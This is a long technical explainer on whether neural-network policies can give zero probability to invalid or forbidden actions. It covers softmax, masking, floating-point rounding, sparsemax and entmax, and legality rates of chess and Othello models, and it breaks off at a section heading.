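# Whether learned policies can assign zero probability to invalid or forbidden actions

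## Policies, actions and kinds of zero

A policy is a function that gives a probability for each action in a given state. The state describes the current situation, and an action is something the player or program could do next. In chess, the state is the position on the board, along with facts such as whose turn it is, and the actions are moves. A learned policy gets its probabilities from a trained neural network. At any moment, some actions on the network's list are impossible, some break the rules, and some are unwanted by the designer. Ideally, these actions would all have zero probability, but a trained network often gives them a very small probability instead. The difference can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how often the program acts.

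Most networks do not produce probabilities directly. In the usual arrangement, which Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, set out, the network outputs an unnormalised score for each action, its logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. Writing l_a for the logit of action a in state s, the probability is

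π(a|s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

where the sum runs over every action b on the list. Huang and Ontañón take four actions with a logit of 1.0 each, so that each has a probability of 0.25. If one of those logits rose to 3.0, its action would have a probability of 0.71 and the other three about 0.10 each. The support of the policy, meaning the set of actions whose probability is above zero, would still contain all four.

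Training determines the logits. Training on examples adjusts the network so that it gives high probability to the actions in a record of earlier decisions. Marosi and Antal (*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, 2026) trained chess models this way on games people played on the website Lichess. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is the same policy or an older copy of it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by self-play from random initial parameters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

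### One list of outputs for every state

A network's designer fixes its number of outputs before training, but the number of valid actions varies from state to state. In Huang and Ontañón's illustration, one state of a game might allow 5 actions and the next 7. Designers therefore merge the actions of all states into one list, and the network computes a logit for every action on it, including those unavailable in the current state.

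For example, OpenSpiel, a software library of games for research, represents the available moves in noughts and crosses as a row of nine ones and zeros. All nine entries start at 1. When the first player takes the centre, the fifth entry becomes 0, but the row still has nine entries.

AlphaZero's list for chess is much longer. Each move combines one of 64 starting squares with one of 73 ways of leaving it. Fifty-six of these are straight-line movements of one to seven squares in eight directions, and eight are knight's moves. The last nine are for a pawn that reaches the far side of the board and becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen. That makes 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 outputs. Many of them would take a piece off the board, such as moving seven squares up from the top row. Removing these and the pawn promotions that start from the wrong row leaves 1,858.

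Designers choose the size of the list. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves and got almost the same playing strength, with slightly slower training. The network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) has 1,968 outputs, and one branch of the network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has 1,880. Even these shorter lists contain far more moves than a player can make on any one turn. A game begins with 20 legal moves, and Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, found that the number typically rises to about 40, then falls as pieces leave the board. Chacoma and Billoni (2024), in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players*, measured an average of about 30, which is 0.6% of AlphaZero's outputs, with a standard deviation of about 12. The figures were similar for championship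 players and beginners.

The share of actions that are available varies widely between games. AlphaZero's list of moves for Go has 362 entries, one for each point of the board and one for passing, and a typical position allows around 250 of them. The share is much smaller in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the game's world champions in 2019. Its policy picks one of up to 30 basic actions such as moving or attacking, one of 4 delays, one of 189 units as a target and one of 81 offsets on the map, which gives 1,837,080 combinations. The network scores the four parts separately, so it does not need an output for each combination, but the game receives a full combination. In the two games against the champions, an average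 of 8.1 basic actions were available at a time, and the average number of available combinations ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero, or roughly 0.4% to 4.4% of the full list.

### A king in check

One chess position can serve as an example throughout. Letters a to h label the columns from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 label the rows from White's side. White has a king on h1, a rook on a1, a knight on d2 and pawns on g2 and h3. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e1 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and the black rook attacks the white king along row 1, so White is in check and must stop the attack on this move. White has exactly three ways to do this. The king can move to h2, the knight can block on f1, or the white rook can capture the black rook on e1.

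AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs divide up as follows in this position.

| What the output stands for | Number of outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No move in any position | 2,814 | One square to the right from h1 |
| A move that no white piece can make here | 1,836 | From c3 to c4, with c3 empty |
| A normal move of a white piece that leaves the king under attack | 19 | Pawn from g2 to g4 |
| A legal move | 3 | Rook takes rook on e1 |

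Positions of this kind are common enough to study in bulk. A player is in check on about 7% of the boards in Marosi and Antal's data, and Chacoma and Billoni found a small cluster of positions with around five legal moves, which they attribute to checks. To see how a model distributes probability in such positions, Marosi and Antal took 8,313 of them and sorted all 1,970 outputs of their models into classes much like those in the table, with separate classes for the three ways out of check. They used python-chess, a program that implements the rules of chess. Such a program is a validity oracle, which means it correctly determines which actions are valid in a given state.

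### Reasons for excluding an action

The simplest reason to exclude an output is that it encodes no move. For example, "one square to the right from h1" leads off the chessboard in every position, so a designer who prefers a shorter list of outputs can leave it out.

Moving the pawn from g2 to g4 is different, because the move is legal in other positions. If the black rook were on e2 instead of e1, White could play it. In the position above the rules do not allow it, so it is an invalid action, but only because of the state. The environment determines what happens when a program tries an invalid action. A chess program refuses the move, while in Dota 2 an attempt to use an ability on an invalid target counts as doing nothing.

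A forbidden action is one that the environment would carry out but that the designer prohibits. Suppose a teacher wants a practice opponent that never captures anything. Capturing a rook is then forbidden, even when it is the best move and the chess program would allow it. Whether an action is invalid or forbidden depends on where the ban is implemented. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compares ordinary chess with a variant that has no castling (moving the king and a rook in the same turn). If the programmer writes the ban into the rules engine, castling is invalid. If the engine still permits castling and only the player is instructed to avoid it, castling is forbidden.

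An action is unseen if it never appears in the training data for this kind of state. Marosi and Antal trained some of their chess models only on games in which no check occurred. For those models, the three legal replies in the example and the 19 moves that leave the king under attack are all unseen, so the training data contain no direct evidence of which group is legal.

Finally, a move may be legal but bad. If White moves the king or the knight, Black's rook takes the white rook on a1 for nothing. Strong players would quickly reject either move, and *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* notes that the moves a top player would realistically consider are far fewer than the legal ones. Chacoma and Billoni show a position in which White's best move leads to an advantage worth about three pawns, while the second-best leaves White about four pawns behind. All the other moves there are still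 legal. Deeper analysis sometimes shows that an apparent blunder wins, but it cannot make an illegal move legal.

These reasons overlap, and an action's absence from the data doesn't show which one applies. A collection of master games might contain no case of a player stepping to h2 in a position like this one because the move is bad. A move from g2 to g4 would be missing because it is invalid, and a promotion to a bishop might be missing only because the occasion for it is rare.

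### Exact, rounded and negligible zeros

An action has an exact zero when the policy's mathematical definition gives it probability 0, which places it outside the policy's support. In AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues give illegal moves exact zeros by applying a mask, which removes every move not on a list of allowed moves, and then rescaling the remaining probabilities.

A computer can also produce a zero by rounding. Huang and Ontañón replace the logit of an invalid action with a large negative number, for example −100,000,000. The exponential of that number is positive but far below 10⁻⁴⁵, which is about the smallest positive value that the common 32-bit number format can hold, so the computer stores 0. When the program draws an action at random, this rounded zero has the same effect as an exact one. Huang and Ontañón's example shows the result as 0.0000, but that printed figure alone doesn't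 establish that the stored value is zero, because a stored value of 0.00004 would look the same to four decimal places.

A negligible probability is positive, and the machine stores it as positive, but it is too small to matter for some purpose. The purpose has to include the number of occasions. If an action has probability p each time and the program draws its actions independently, the chance that the action occurs at least once in n draws is

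1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an action has probability p = 0.0001 at every decision, the chance of taking it at least once is 0.4% over 40 moves, about the number a chess player makes in a typical game, and 63% over 10,000 moves. OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions per hero in a 45-minute game, so a single hero would take such an action at least once in about 86% of games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. At 80 moves a game, counting both sides, it would take such an action about 350,000 times.

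The chance that an action with probability p per move occurs at least once in n moves is at most n times p. A probability of one in a million per move is therefore enough to keep that chance below or at 1% over 10,000 moves, while a billion moves would require one in a hundred billion. Only p = 0 keeps the chance below 1% for every n. In practice p varies from state to state, so the chance of no occurrence is the product of the separate values of (1 − p) rather than (1 − p)^n, but the conclusion holds as long as the risk does not shrink quickly over time. It would not apply to a program that always took its most probable action, since an action with probability 0.0001 would never be the most probable.

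*Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess language models, reports that AI models in Kaggle's Game Arena play without a list of legal moves. A model that fails to produce a legal move gets three more attempts and forfeits the game if they all fail. If a model had a legal-move mass of 0.9, meaning that 90% of its probability lies on legal moves before any mask, and its attempts were independent, it would fail all four with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Its chance of forfeiting over 40 moves would then be about 0.4%. This estimate is probably too low, because a model that misreads a position once is likely to misread it again, and most of its failures may come in a few hard positions, such as those with a king in check.

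In the earlier example, a pawn moves from g2 to g4 while the black rook attacks the king. Can a policy assign this move a probability of zero, given how the network computes its outputs and how it learned? And is zero justified, rather than a small probability that matches how often the move could really occur?

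## Which output layers can produce an exact zero

The output layer is the last step of a network and turns logits into probabilities. If that layer is softmax, it can't give any action a probability of exactly zero, however long the network trains. Softmax divides exp(l_a), the exponential of action a's logit, by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. The exponential of a finite number is positive, and the sum has finitely many terms, so both are positive and finite, and so is their ratio. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) calls this property full support and treats it as a limitation of softmax. The proof requires finite logits, so it doesn't apply when a mask sets logits to minus infinity.

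Softmax can still make a probability very small. When one action's probability is divided by another's, the denominators cancel:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp(l_a − l_b)

Under softmax, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 1 makes one action 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as probable. Since no probability exceeds 1, an action whose logit is g below the highest has a probability of at most exp(−g). A gap of about 25.3 therefore keeps an action's probability to one in a hundred billion, the limit required for a billion moves.

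Limiting the gaps between logits also sets a minimum probability for every output. If none of AlphaZero's 4,672 logits were more than 10 below the highest, each output would have a probability of at least one in 103 million. Over 44 million games of 80 moves each, a program without a mask would then take any given illegal move at least about 34 times on average.

### Rounding inside the computer

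The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), a study of numerical failures in language models, gives −103.28 as the input at which a 32-bit exponential reaches this limit, and −92.19 as the equivalent for the shorter bfloat16 format. Because computers round to the nearest available number, the 32-bit exponential doesn't become zero until the input falls to about −104.

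Programs usually subtract the highest logit from all the logits before exponentiating, which doesn't change the probabilities because the gaps between logits stay the same. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) recommends this because it prevents numbers from becoming too large to store and makes harmful rounding to zero less likely. The largest exponential is then exactly 1, so the denominator can't round to zero, but an action whose logit is about 104 or more below the highest still gets a stored probability of 0. The program can still store a finite log-probability for that action, such as −150, if it computes it directly from the logits.

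Rounding can also affect the random draw. One common method adds a random number, known as Gumbel noise, to each logit and picks the action with the highest total. In exact arithmetic, this picks each action with its softmax probability, and even very unlikely actions are sometimes picked because the noise has no upper limit. A computer generates the noise from random numbers of limited resolution, so the noise has a maximum. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical library from Google, this maximum is about 16 for 32-bit numbers by default and about 32 in a mode that takes roughly twice as much computation. The documentation also describes default draws as biased for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻¹⁴ in the other mode.

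Suppose a move's logit is 30 below the best move's, which makes its probability about 10⁻¹³. If its noise is at most 16, it can be chosen only if the best move's noise falls below −14. The chance of that is about exp(−1,200,000), so the program will never make the move even though its stored probability is positive.

*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found a visible effect of this kind in text generators. With 32-bit noise, the text was less varied than the stated probabilities implied, and 64-bit noise restored the variety. Capping the 64-bit noise at the 32-bit upper limit gave results similar to those with 32-bit noise, which is good evidence that the limit was the cause. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 64-bit sampling for this reason.

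Other samplers may do better. *GRAFT* (2026) tested the standard sampler of PyTorch, another widely used library, which divides each probability by a random number and picks the largest result. In 400,000 draws with 32-bit numbers, unlikely words as a group came up 0.993 times as often as they should have, with an uncertainty of 0.011. A single word with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would come up only 0.04 times on average in that many draws, so the test can't show whether such a word is ever drawn.

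This kind of zero depends on the number format and the library, and changing either may make the action's probability nonzero again, so it is a poor way to exclude an action on purpose.

### Sparsemax and entmax

Some output layers produce exact zeros by definition. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced, subtracts the same number τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

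p_a = max(0, l_a − τ)

τ is the value that makes the results add up to 1. Geometrically, sparsemax finds the list of probabilities closest to the logits.

In the position with the white king in check, suppose a network gives a logit of 2.0 to the rook's capture on e1, 1.5 to the illegal pawn move to g4 and 0.1 to the legal king move to h2. The following calculation ignores all other outputs.

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest: 2.0, 1.5, 0.1.
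2. Find the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th logit exceeds the sum of the first k logits. For k = 1, 3.0 exceeds 2.0. For k = 2, 4.0 exceeds 3.5. For k = 3, 1.3 does not exceed 3.6. So k is 2, and two moves keep a positive probability.
3. Subtract 1 from the sum of those two logits and divide by k, which gives τ = (3.5 − 1) / 2 = 1.25.
4. Subtract τ from each logit. The capture gets 0.75 and the pawn move 0.25. The king move comes out at −1.15, which becomes 0.

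The legal king move would have a probability of zero at any logit up to 1.25, while the illegal pawn move now has a probability of 0.25.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, generalised sparsemax to a family of layers called entmax, with a setting α:

p_a = max(0, (α − 1) l_a − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

α-entmax is sparsemax at α = 2 and approaches softmax as α approaches 1. At α = 1.5, the layer halves each logit, subtracts τ, squares the positive results and sets the rest to zero. The halved logits in the example are 1.0, 0.75 and 0.05, and τ is about 0.179. The king move's 0.05 is below τ, so the move again gets zero probability.

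| Output layer | Rook takes e1 | Pawn to g4 (illegal) | King to h2 | Logit above which king to h2 gets a positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 | Any finite logit |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) explains that the pattern of zeros depends on the input and that a larger α tends to produce more of them. With only two actions, the lower-scoring one gets zero probability once the gap between their scores reaches 1/(α − 1). The required gap is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for α = 1.5, 10 for α = 1.1 and infinite for softmax.

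The difference comes from the entropy term. Each of these layers picks the probabilities that maximise the average logit plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over more actions. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026), a review of these methods, attributes softmax's full support to the steepness of its entropy term, −Σ p ln p, near zero. The slope of that term is −ln p − 1, which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so giving an action a tiny amount of probability always increases the total, however low the action's logit. Sparsemax uses ½ Σ p(1 − p), whose slope is never more than ½, so a low enough logit outweighs it and the action gets exactly zero probability.

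Exact zeros don't have to make a model less accurate. Peters and colleagues trained models to inflect words in many languages. With the larger training sets, replacing the output softmax with sparsemax raised average accuracy from 93.15% to 94.59%.

### How an action can leave zero again

Training adjusts logits using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each logit would change the result. In the example, raising the king move's logit from 0.1 to 0.2 changes none of the three sparsemax probabilities. Martins and Astudillo derive the general rule. If |S| is the number of actions in the support, the derivative of p_i with respect to l_j is 1 − 1/|S| when i and j are the same action in the support, −1/|S| when they are different actions in the support, and 0 when either is outside it. Here |S| is 2, so the probability of each move in the support has a derivative of 0.5 with respect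 to its own logit and −0.5 with respect to the other's, and every derivative involving the king move is zero.

A training objective computed only from the sparsemax probabilities therefore gives the king move's logit no gradient. Under softmax, the derivative of the move's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.08 here. This derivative becomes very small as p falls but never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. Training on other moves or positions can still change the logit under sparsemax, because the same network weights contribute to many logits in many states.

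When the training data include the correct move, there is a better remedy. The usual loss for softmax is −ln p for the recorded move, which is infinite if that move has a probability of zero. Martins and Astudillo considered adding a small constant to each probability, but the resulting loss is not convex, which makes it harder to minimise reliably. They constructed another loss instead, with a gradient equal to the predicted probabilities minus the target. If the recorded move is king to h2, the gradient is

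(0.75, 0.25, 0) − (0, 0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25, −1)

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of these numbers from the logits, so it raises the king move's logit and lowers the other two. If each step subtracts half the gradient directly from the logits, the king move's probability is still zero after the first step but rises to 0.23 after the second. The loss starts at about 1.96 and is finite throughout.

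The matched loss reaches zero when the correct move's logit is at least 1 above all the others, and every other move then has a probability of exactly zero. Softmax's usual loss never reaches zero at finite logits. However, the matched loss needs a correct answer for each example, and reinforcement learning provides only rewards for the actions the program tried.

### Sparse policies in reinforcement learning

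Lee, Choi and Oh (2017) brought sparsemax to reinforcement learning in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards, and add a bonus of λ × ½(1 − π(a|s)) to the reward for each action. The designer chooses the weight λ. Averaged over the policy's actions, the bonus equals λ times the entropy term of sparsemax, which is a special case of Tsallis entropy. The best policy for the modified task is sparsemax applied to Q(s,a)/λ, where Q(s,a) is the expected total future reward, including bonuses, after taking action a in state s.

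The weight λ controls how many actions have a positive probability. If the three values in the example were Q values instead of logits, λ = 1 would give (0.75, 0.25, 0) as before. At λ = 0.5 the best action would have probability 1, and at λ = 4 the policy would be about (0.53, 0.41, 0.06).

Lee and colleagues prove that this policy's loss of reward, compared with the best policy for the original task, is at most λ/(1 − γ) × (N − 1)/(2N), where N is the number of actions and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The corresponding softmax policy loses at most λ/(1 − γ) × ln N. With 4,672 actions, the two limits are about 0.5 and 8.4 times λ/(1 − γ). Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, point out that softmax's limit grows indefinitely with the number of actions, because many small probabilities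 on poor actions add up. These limits are worst cases, but the measured losses followed the same pattern when Lee and colleagues simulated a unicycle with increasing numbers of actions.

With 25 actions in that simulation, the share with positive probability under the sparse policy rose from 0.24 to 0.99 as λ increased from 0.1 to 100. For softmax, the reported share rose from 0.79 to 1.00. It should have been 1.00 throughout, because softmax mathematically gives every action a positive probability, so the program probably rounded some very small probabilities to zero.

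A drawback of exact zeros is that the policy may stop trying good actions. If the program underestimates an action's value, sparsemax can give that action zero probability, and the program then collects no new experience that would correct the estimate. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that sparsemax methods that learn action values typically perform worse than their softmax counterparts because they often explore too little.

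Lee and colleagues had found the opposite. They compared 28 algorithms, and four of the five best at balancing a pendulum used sparsemax to choose which actions to try. But they averaged only three runs per algorithm and used two simple control tasks, so this is weak evidence about games with thousands of moves.

Researchers have tested entmax policies mostly at modest scale, and larger tests still seem to be missing. According to da Costa and Modenesi, faster programs have made entmax practical inside mid-sized language models, where it determines which earlier words the network uses. They also warn that if a program learns both α and the weight of the entropy bonus during training, exploration can collapse without any obvious sign.

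### Zeros added after training

A designer can also leave softmax in place during training and delete small probabilities when the program acts. The simplest method is greedy choice, which gives the most probable action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. Language models more often use a milder rule, of which there are three common versions:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words.
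- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable words until their total probability reaches p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one.

All three then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the chess example, top-k with k = 2 gives the rook's capture 0.62, the illegal pawn move 0.38 and the king move 0. Top-p with p = 0.9 gives the same result, because the first two moves have 91% of the probability. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 removes only moves whose logits are more than ln 10, or about 2.3, below the highest, so it keeps the king move, which is 1.9 below.

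In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) object that these rules make a model generate text from a different distribution than the one it trained with. They trained language models with entmax instead, so that the zeros were already present during training. They also note that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, becomes infinite if even one word in the text has zero probability. Researchers had therefore often generated text from the shortened distribution but reported the perplexity of the full softmax.

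DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, removes actions whose probabilities fall below a threshold and chooses randomly among the rest (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Without the threshold, even a small chance of a blunder on each move would add up over a long game. DeepNash still chooses randomly because Stratego players can't see the identity of their opponent's pieces, and a player who always made the most probable move would be easy to predict.

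### Outputs that can never rank first

Some outputs may have zero probability in every state under greedy choice because of how the network computes logits. The last layer typically computes each output's logit by multiplying features of the state by that output's weights, summing the results and adding a constant. Large language models have far fewer features than outputs, and such a layer is called low-rank.

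If a network has one feature h and three outputs with logits −h, −0.1 and h, the second output never ranks first, because either h or −h is always at least 0. More generally, an output can never have the single highest logit if its weights and constant are a weighted average of those of other outputs. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

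*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) described this weakness of language models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models and found that 13 had words that could never be the most probable output. These words were very rare, so the effect on quality was probably small.

An output that can never rank first still has a positive softmax probability, sometimes a large one. In the example, its probability at h = 0 is 0.31, so a program that samples would choose it almost a third of the time in that state, while a greedy program would never choose it.

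### Low scores and broken rules

Sparse layers and thresholds choose which actions get zero probability using only their scores, so an invalid action with a high score can keep a positive probability. In predicting the past participle of "draw", one of Peters and colleagues' models gave a positive probability to three answers and zero to every other string of letters. The incorrect "drawed" received 66.4%, while the correct answer, "drawn", received 32.2%.

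Sparsemax would exclude every illegal chess move only if each illegal move's logit were at or below τ in every position, and τ changes with the position. For every legal move to stay available, its logit would have to be above τ, even if the move is nearly always bad. Whether the logits separate legal from illegal moves this way depends on what the network has learned. If all 4,672 logits were equal, sparsemax would give every output the same positive probability, as softmax does.

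## What training on examples does to actions that never appear

Each training example pairs a state with the one action that someone recorded for it. The example doesn't label the other actions as legal or illegal. If it pairs the king-in-check position with the rook's capture on e1, the illegal pawn move to g4 and the legal king move to h2 are both absent.

Cross-entropy is the name of the usual softmax loss, −ln π(y|s), where y is the recorded action. Substituting the softmax formula gives

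L = −l_y + ln Σ_b exp(l_b)

The derivative of the second term with respect to the logit l_a is exp(l_a) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability of a. The first term contributes −1 if a is the recorded action and nothing otherwise. Therefore

∂L/∂l_a = π(a|s) − t_a

where the target t_a is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for every other action. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target.

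In the earlier example, softmax gave the capture a probability of 0.57, the pawn move 0.35 and the king move 0.09. If the recorded move is the capture, the gradients are −0.43, 0.35 and 0.09. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the capture's logit rises and the other two fall. The pawn move's logit falls about four times as fast as the king move's only because its probability was higher, not because the move is illegal.

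Over many examples of the same state, the average gradient for action a's logit is π(a|s) − q_a, where q_a is the share of examples that record action a. If players choose a legal move 1% of the time, training lowers its logit in 99% of the examples and raises it in the rest, and the two effects balance when the predicted probability is 1%. For an unseen action q_a is 0, so the effects would balance only at a probability of exactly zero. Softmax can't output exactly zero, so the logit keeps falling for as long as training continues. Some training recipes use label smoothing, which gives every output a small positive target. An unseen action's probability then settles near that target.

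### A probability that falls as one over time

Suppose a program stores a separate logit for every action in every state, so that training on one position has no effect on any other. The king-in-check position comes up again and again, always with the capture as the recorded move. Let U be the total probability of the other m outputs, and assume that they share it equally. If η is the learning rate, which scales each step of gradient descent, then one step has these effects:

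1. It lowers each of the other logits by ηU/m.
2. It raises the capture's logit by ηU.
3. The gap between them therefore grows by ηU(1 + 1/m).

Once U is small, it is nearly proportional to exp(−gap), so the step multiplies it by about 1 − ηU(1 + 1/m). This means that 1/U grows by about η(1 + 1/m), which is the same amount at every step. After t steps,

U ≈ 1 / (η(1 + 1/m) t)

AlphaZero's list has 4,672 outputs, so m is 4,671 and the factor 1 + 1/m hardly matters. With η = 1 and equal logits at the start, the other outputs together have a probability of about 1% after 100 steps, 0.01% after 10,000 and 0.0001% after a million. Progress slows because the gradient on an unseen action equals that action's probability, so the two shrink together. Reaching one in a hundred billion, the limit needed for a billion moves, would take about a hundred billion repetitions of this one position. If the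 examples record several different moves, the constant changes, but the probability of an unseen move still falls roughly as 1/t.

This rate applies to plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Many networks are instead trained with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This partly cancels the shrinking of the gradient, so Adam can lower an unseen action's logit faster. But the logit is still finite after a finite number of finite steps, so the action's probability remains positive.

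### How one example changes other positions

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) took its training positions from 10 million Lichess games and its test positions from games played in a different month. Only 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game. For the rest, a program with separate logits for each position would still have its starting values. If these were equal, it would choose at random among the paper's 1,968 possible outputs. With about 30 legal moves per position, it would choose a legal move about 1.5% of the time.

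A neural network does much better because the same parameters contribute to its logits in every position. As described earlier, the last layer multiplies features of the state by each output's weights. Write h(s) for the list of features in state s. Ignoring the added constants and any changes to earlier layers, one training step in state s changes the logit of action a in another state s′ by

−η (π(a|s) − t_a) × h(s)·h(s′)

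where the dot stands for multiplying matching features and adding up the results. If the two states have similar features, lowering a move's logit in one also lowers it in the other. If the features have little in common, the effect is small, and if the product is negative, the logit rises. An unseen action's logit can therefore go up during some steps, which never happens with separate logits.

A network could learn from examples alone that the pawn move to g4 doesn't answer a check. One feature might be 1 whenever the pawn is on g2 with two empty squares ahead of it, and another might be 1 whenever the king is under attack and the pawn move would leave it there. In positions without a check, players sometimes make the pawn move, so the weight on the first feature settles where the predicted probability roughly matches how often they do. When the second feature is 1, they never make the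 move, so every such example lowers that feature's weight, and no example raises it. This lowers the pawn move's logit in all positions with that feature, including ones the network has never seen.

The same process can suppress a legal move. If strong players avoid moving the king to h2 because it loses a rook, a network with a feature for losing a rook would also learn to give that move a low logit.

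Unseen moves lose probability only if they compete with the recorded move. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network that takes a position and a single move and predicts the chance of winning after that move. They trained it only on legal moves, so no example corrected its predictions for illegal ones. When they selected the move with the highest prediction from the whole list, it was legal in 0.5% of positions from the test games, below the 1.5% expected from random choice, and in 10.5% of positions from a collection of chess puzzles. In normal use, a rules engine supplies the legal moves, so the network's predictions for illegal ones don't matter.

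### Legal top moves and legal-move mass

Researchers use two main measures of legality. One is the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is legal. The other is the legal-move mass, which is the total probability the model assigns to legal moves.

The two measures can differ considerably. In the softmax example, the most probable move is the capture, which is legal, so the position counts as a success by the first measure. But the legal-move mass is only 0.65, so a program that sampled its move from these probabilities would play the illegal pawn move about a third of the time. Conversely, if one illegal move had a probability of 0.10 and 30 legal moves had 0.03 each, the top move would be illegal even though the legal-move mass was 0.90.

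The share of legal moves in a large random sample from a model estimates its legal-move mass, provided that the program leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 has no effect, but a temperature of 0.2 makes the gaps between logits five times as large. This shifts probability towards the highest-ranked actions, so the share of legal moves in the sample can differ from the legal-move mass.

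### Early results, 2020 to 2024

The early studies trained fairly small models on records of games. In *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, on English descriptions of about 23,000 chess games. Of the 156,316 moves it then generated, 503 (0.32%) broke the movement rules for their piece. The true share of illegal moves was probably higher, because the test checked only how each kind of piece moves, and a move can follow those rules and still leave the player's own king in check.

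The error rate varied a lot between pieces. 2.04% of queen moves were illegal, compared with 0.03% of pawn moves. When Feldman and Bucchiarone reduced the training text to about a sixteenth, the error rate for bishops rose from 0.35% to 63%, while for rooks it stayed at around 0.1%. A model can therefore learn one rule of a game almost perfectly and another hardly at all. The researchers suggest that bishop moves are harder to learn because the row and the column change together.

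Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's. The model had 60 outputs, one for each square that is free at the start, and received only the sequence of moves, without a board or any rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. The error rate was 5.17% after training on games by human players, and 93.29% before any training.

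Random games help a model learn the rules because every legal move can appear in them, whereas strong players avoid many legal moves. But the set of random games was also more than 170 times as large, and size may explain most of the difference. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested this idea with 16 million chess games between people. Two models learned to predict the text of these games one character at a time. The model with 50 million parameters made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and the one with 25 million did so 99.6% of the time. Evidently, a model can learn to make legal moves almost always from human games if there are many of them, even though chess has more complicated rules than Othello.

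Karvonen's study also gives an estimate of the total probability that the models assign to legal moves. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen sampled five moves from each model at a temperature of 1. Of these moves, 99.9% were legal for the larger model and 99.8% for the smaller one. A model that assigned a probability of 0.999 to legal moves at every turn would still have about a 4% chance of making at least one illegal move over 40 moves.

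Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with the cross-entropy loss to predict the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, ranked highest in each position. This kind of training is called behaviour cloning. They normally removed illegal moves before the network played, but left them in for this test. The table shows the share of positions in which the network's most probable move was legal.

| Source of the 1,000 positions | Legal top move |
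|---|---|
| An encyclopedia of openings | 100.0% |
| Puzzles | 99.6% |
| Test games | 99.5% |

The puzzle positions are the most interesting because they are unusual. Only 1.33% of Ruoss and colleagues' full set of puzzles started from a position in the training data, but the network did as well on puzzles as on ordinary games. The difference between 99.6% and 99.5% is a single position, so it isn't evidence that puzzles are easier. The result for openings doesn't establish that the rate of illegal moves is exactly zero. A network that chose an illegal move in one opening out of a thousand would still have more than a one in three chance of passing this test.

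### Evidence for a rule inside the network

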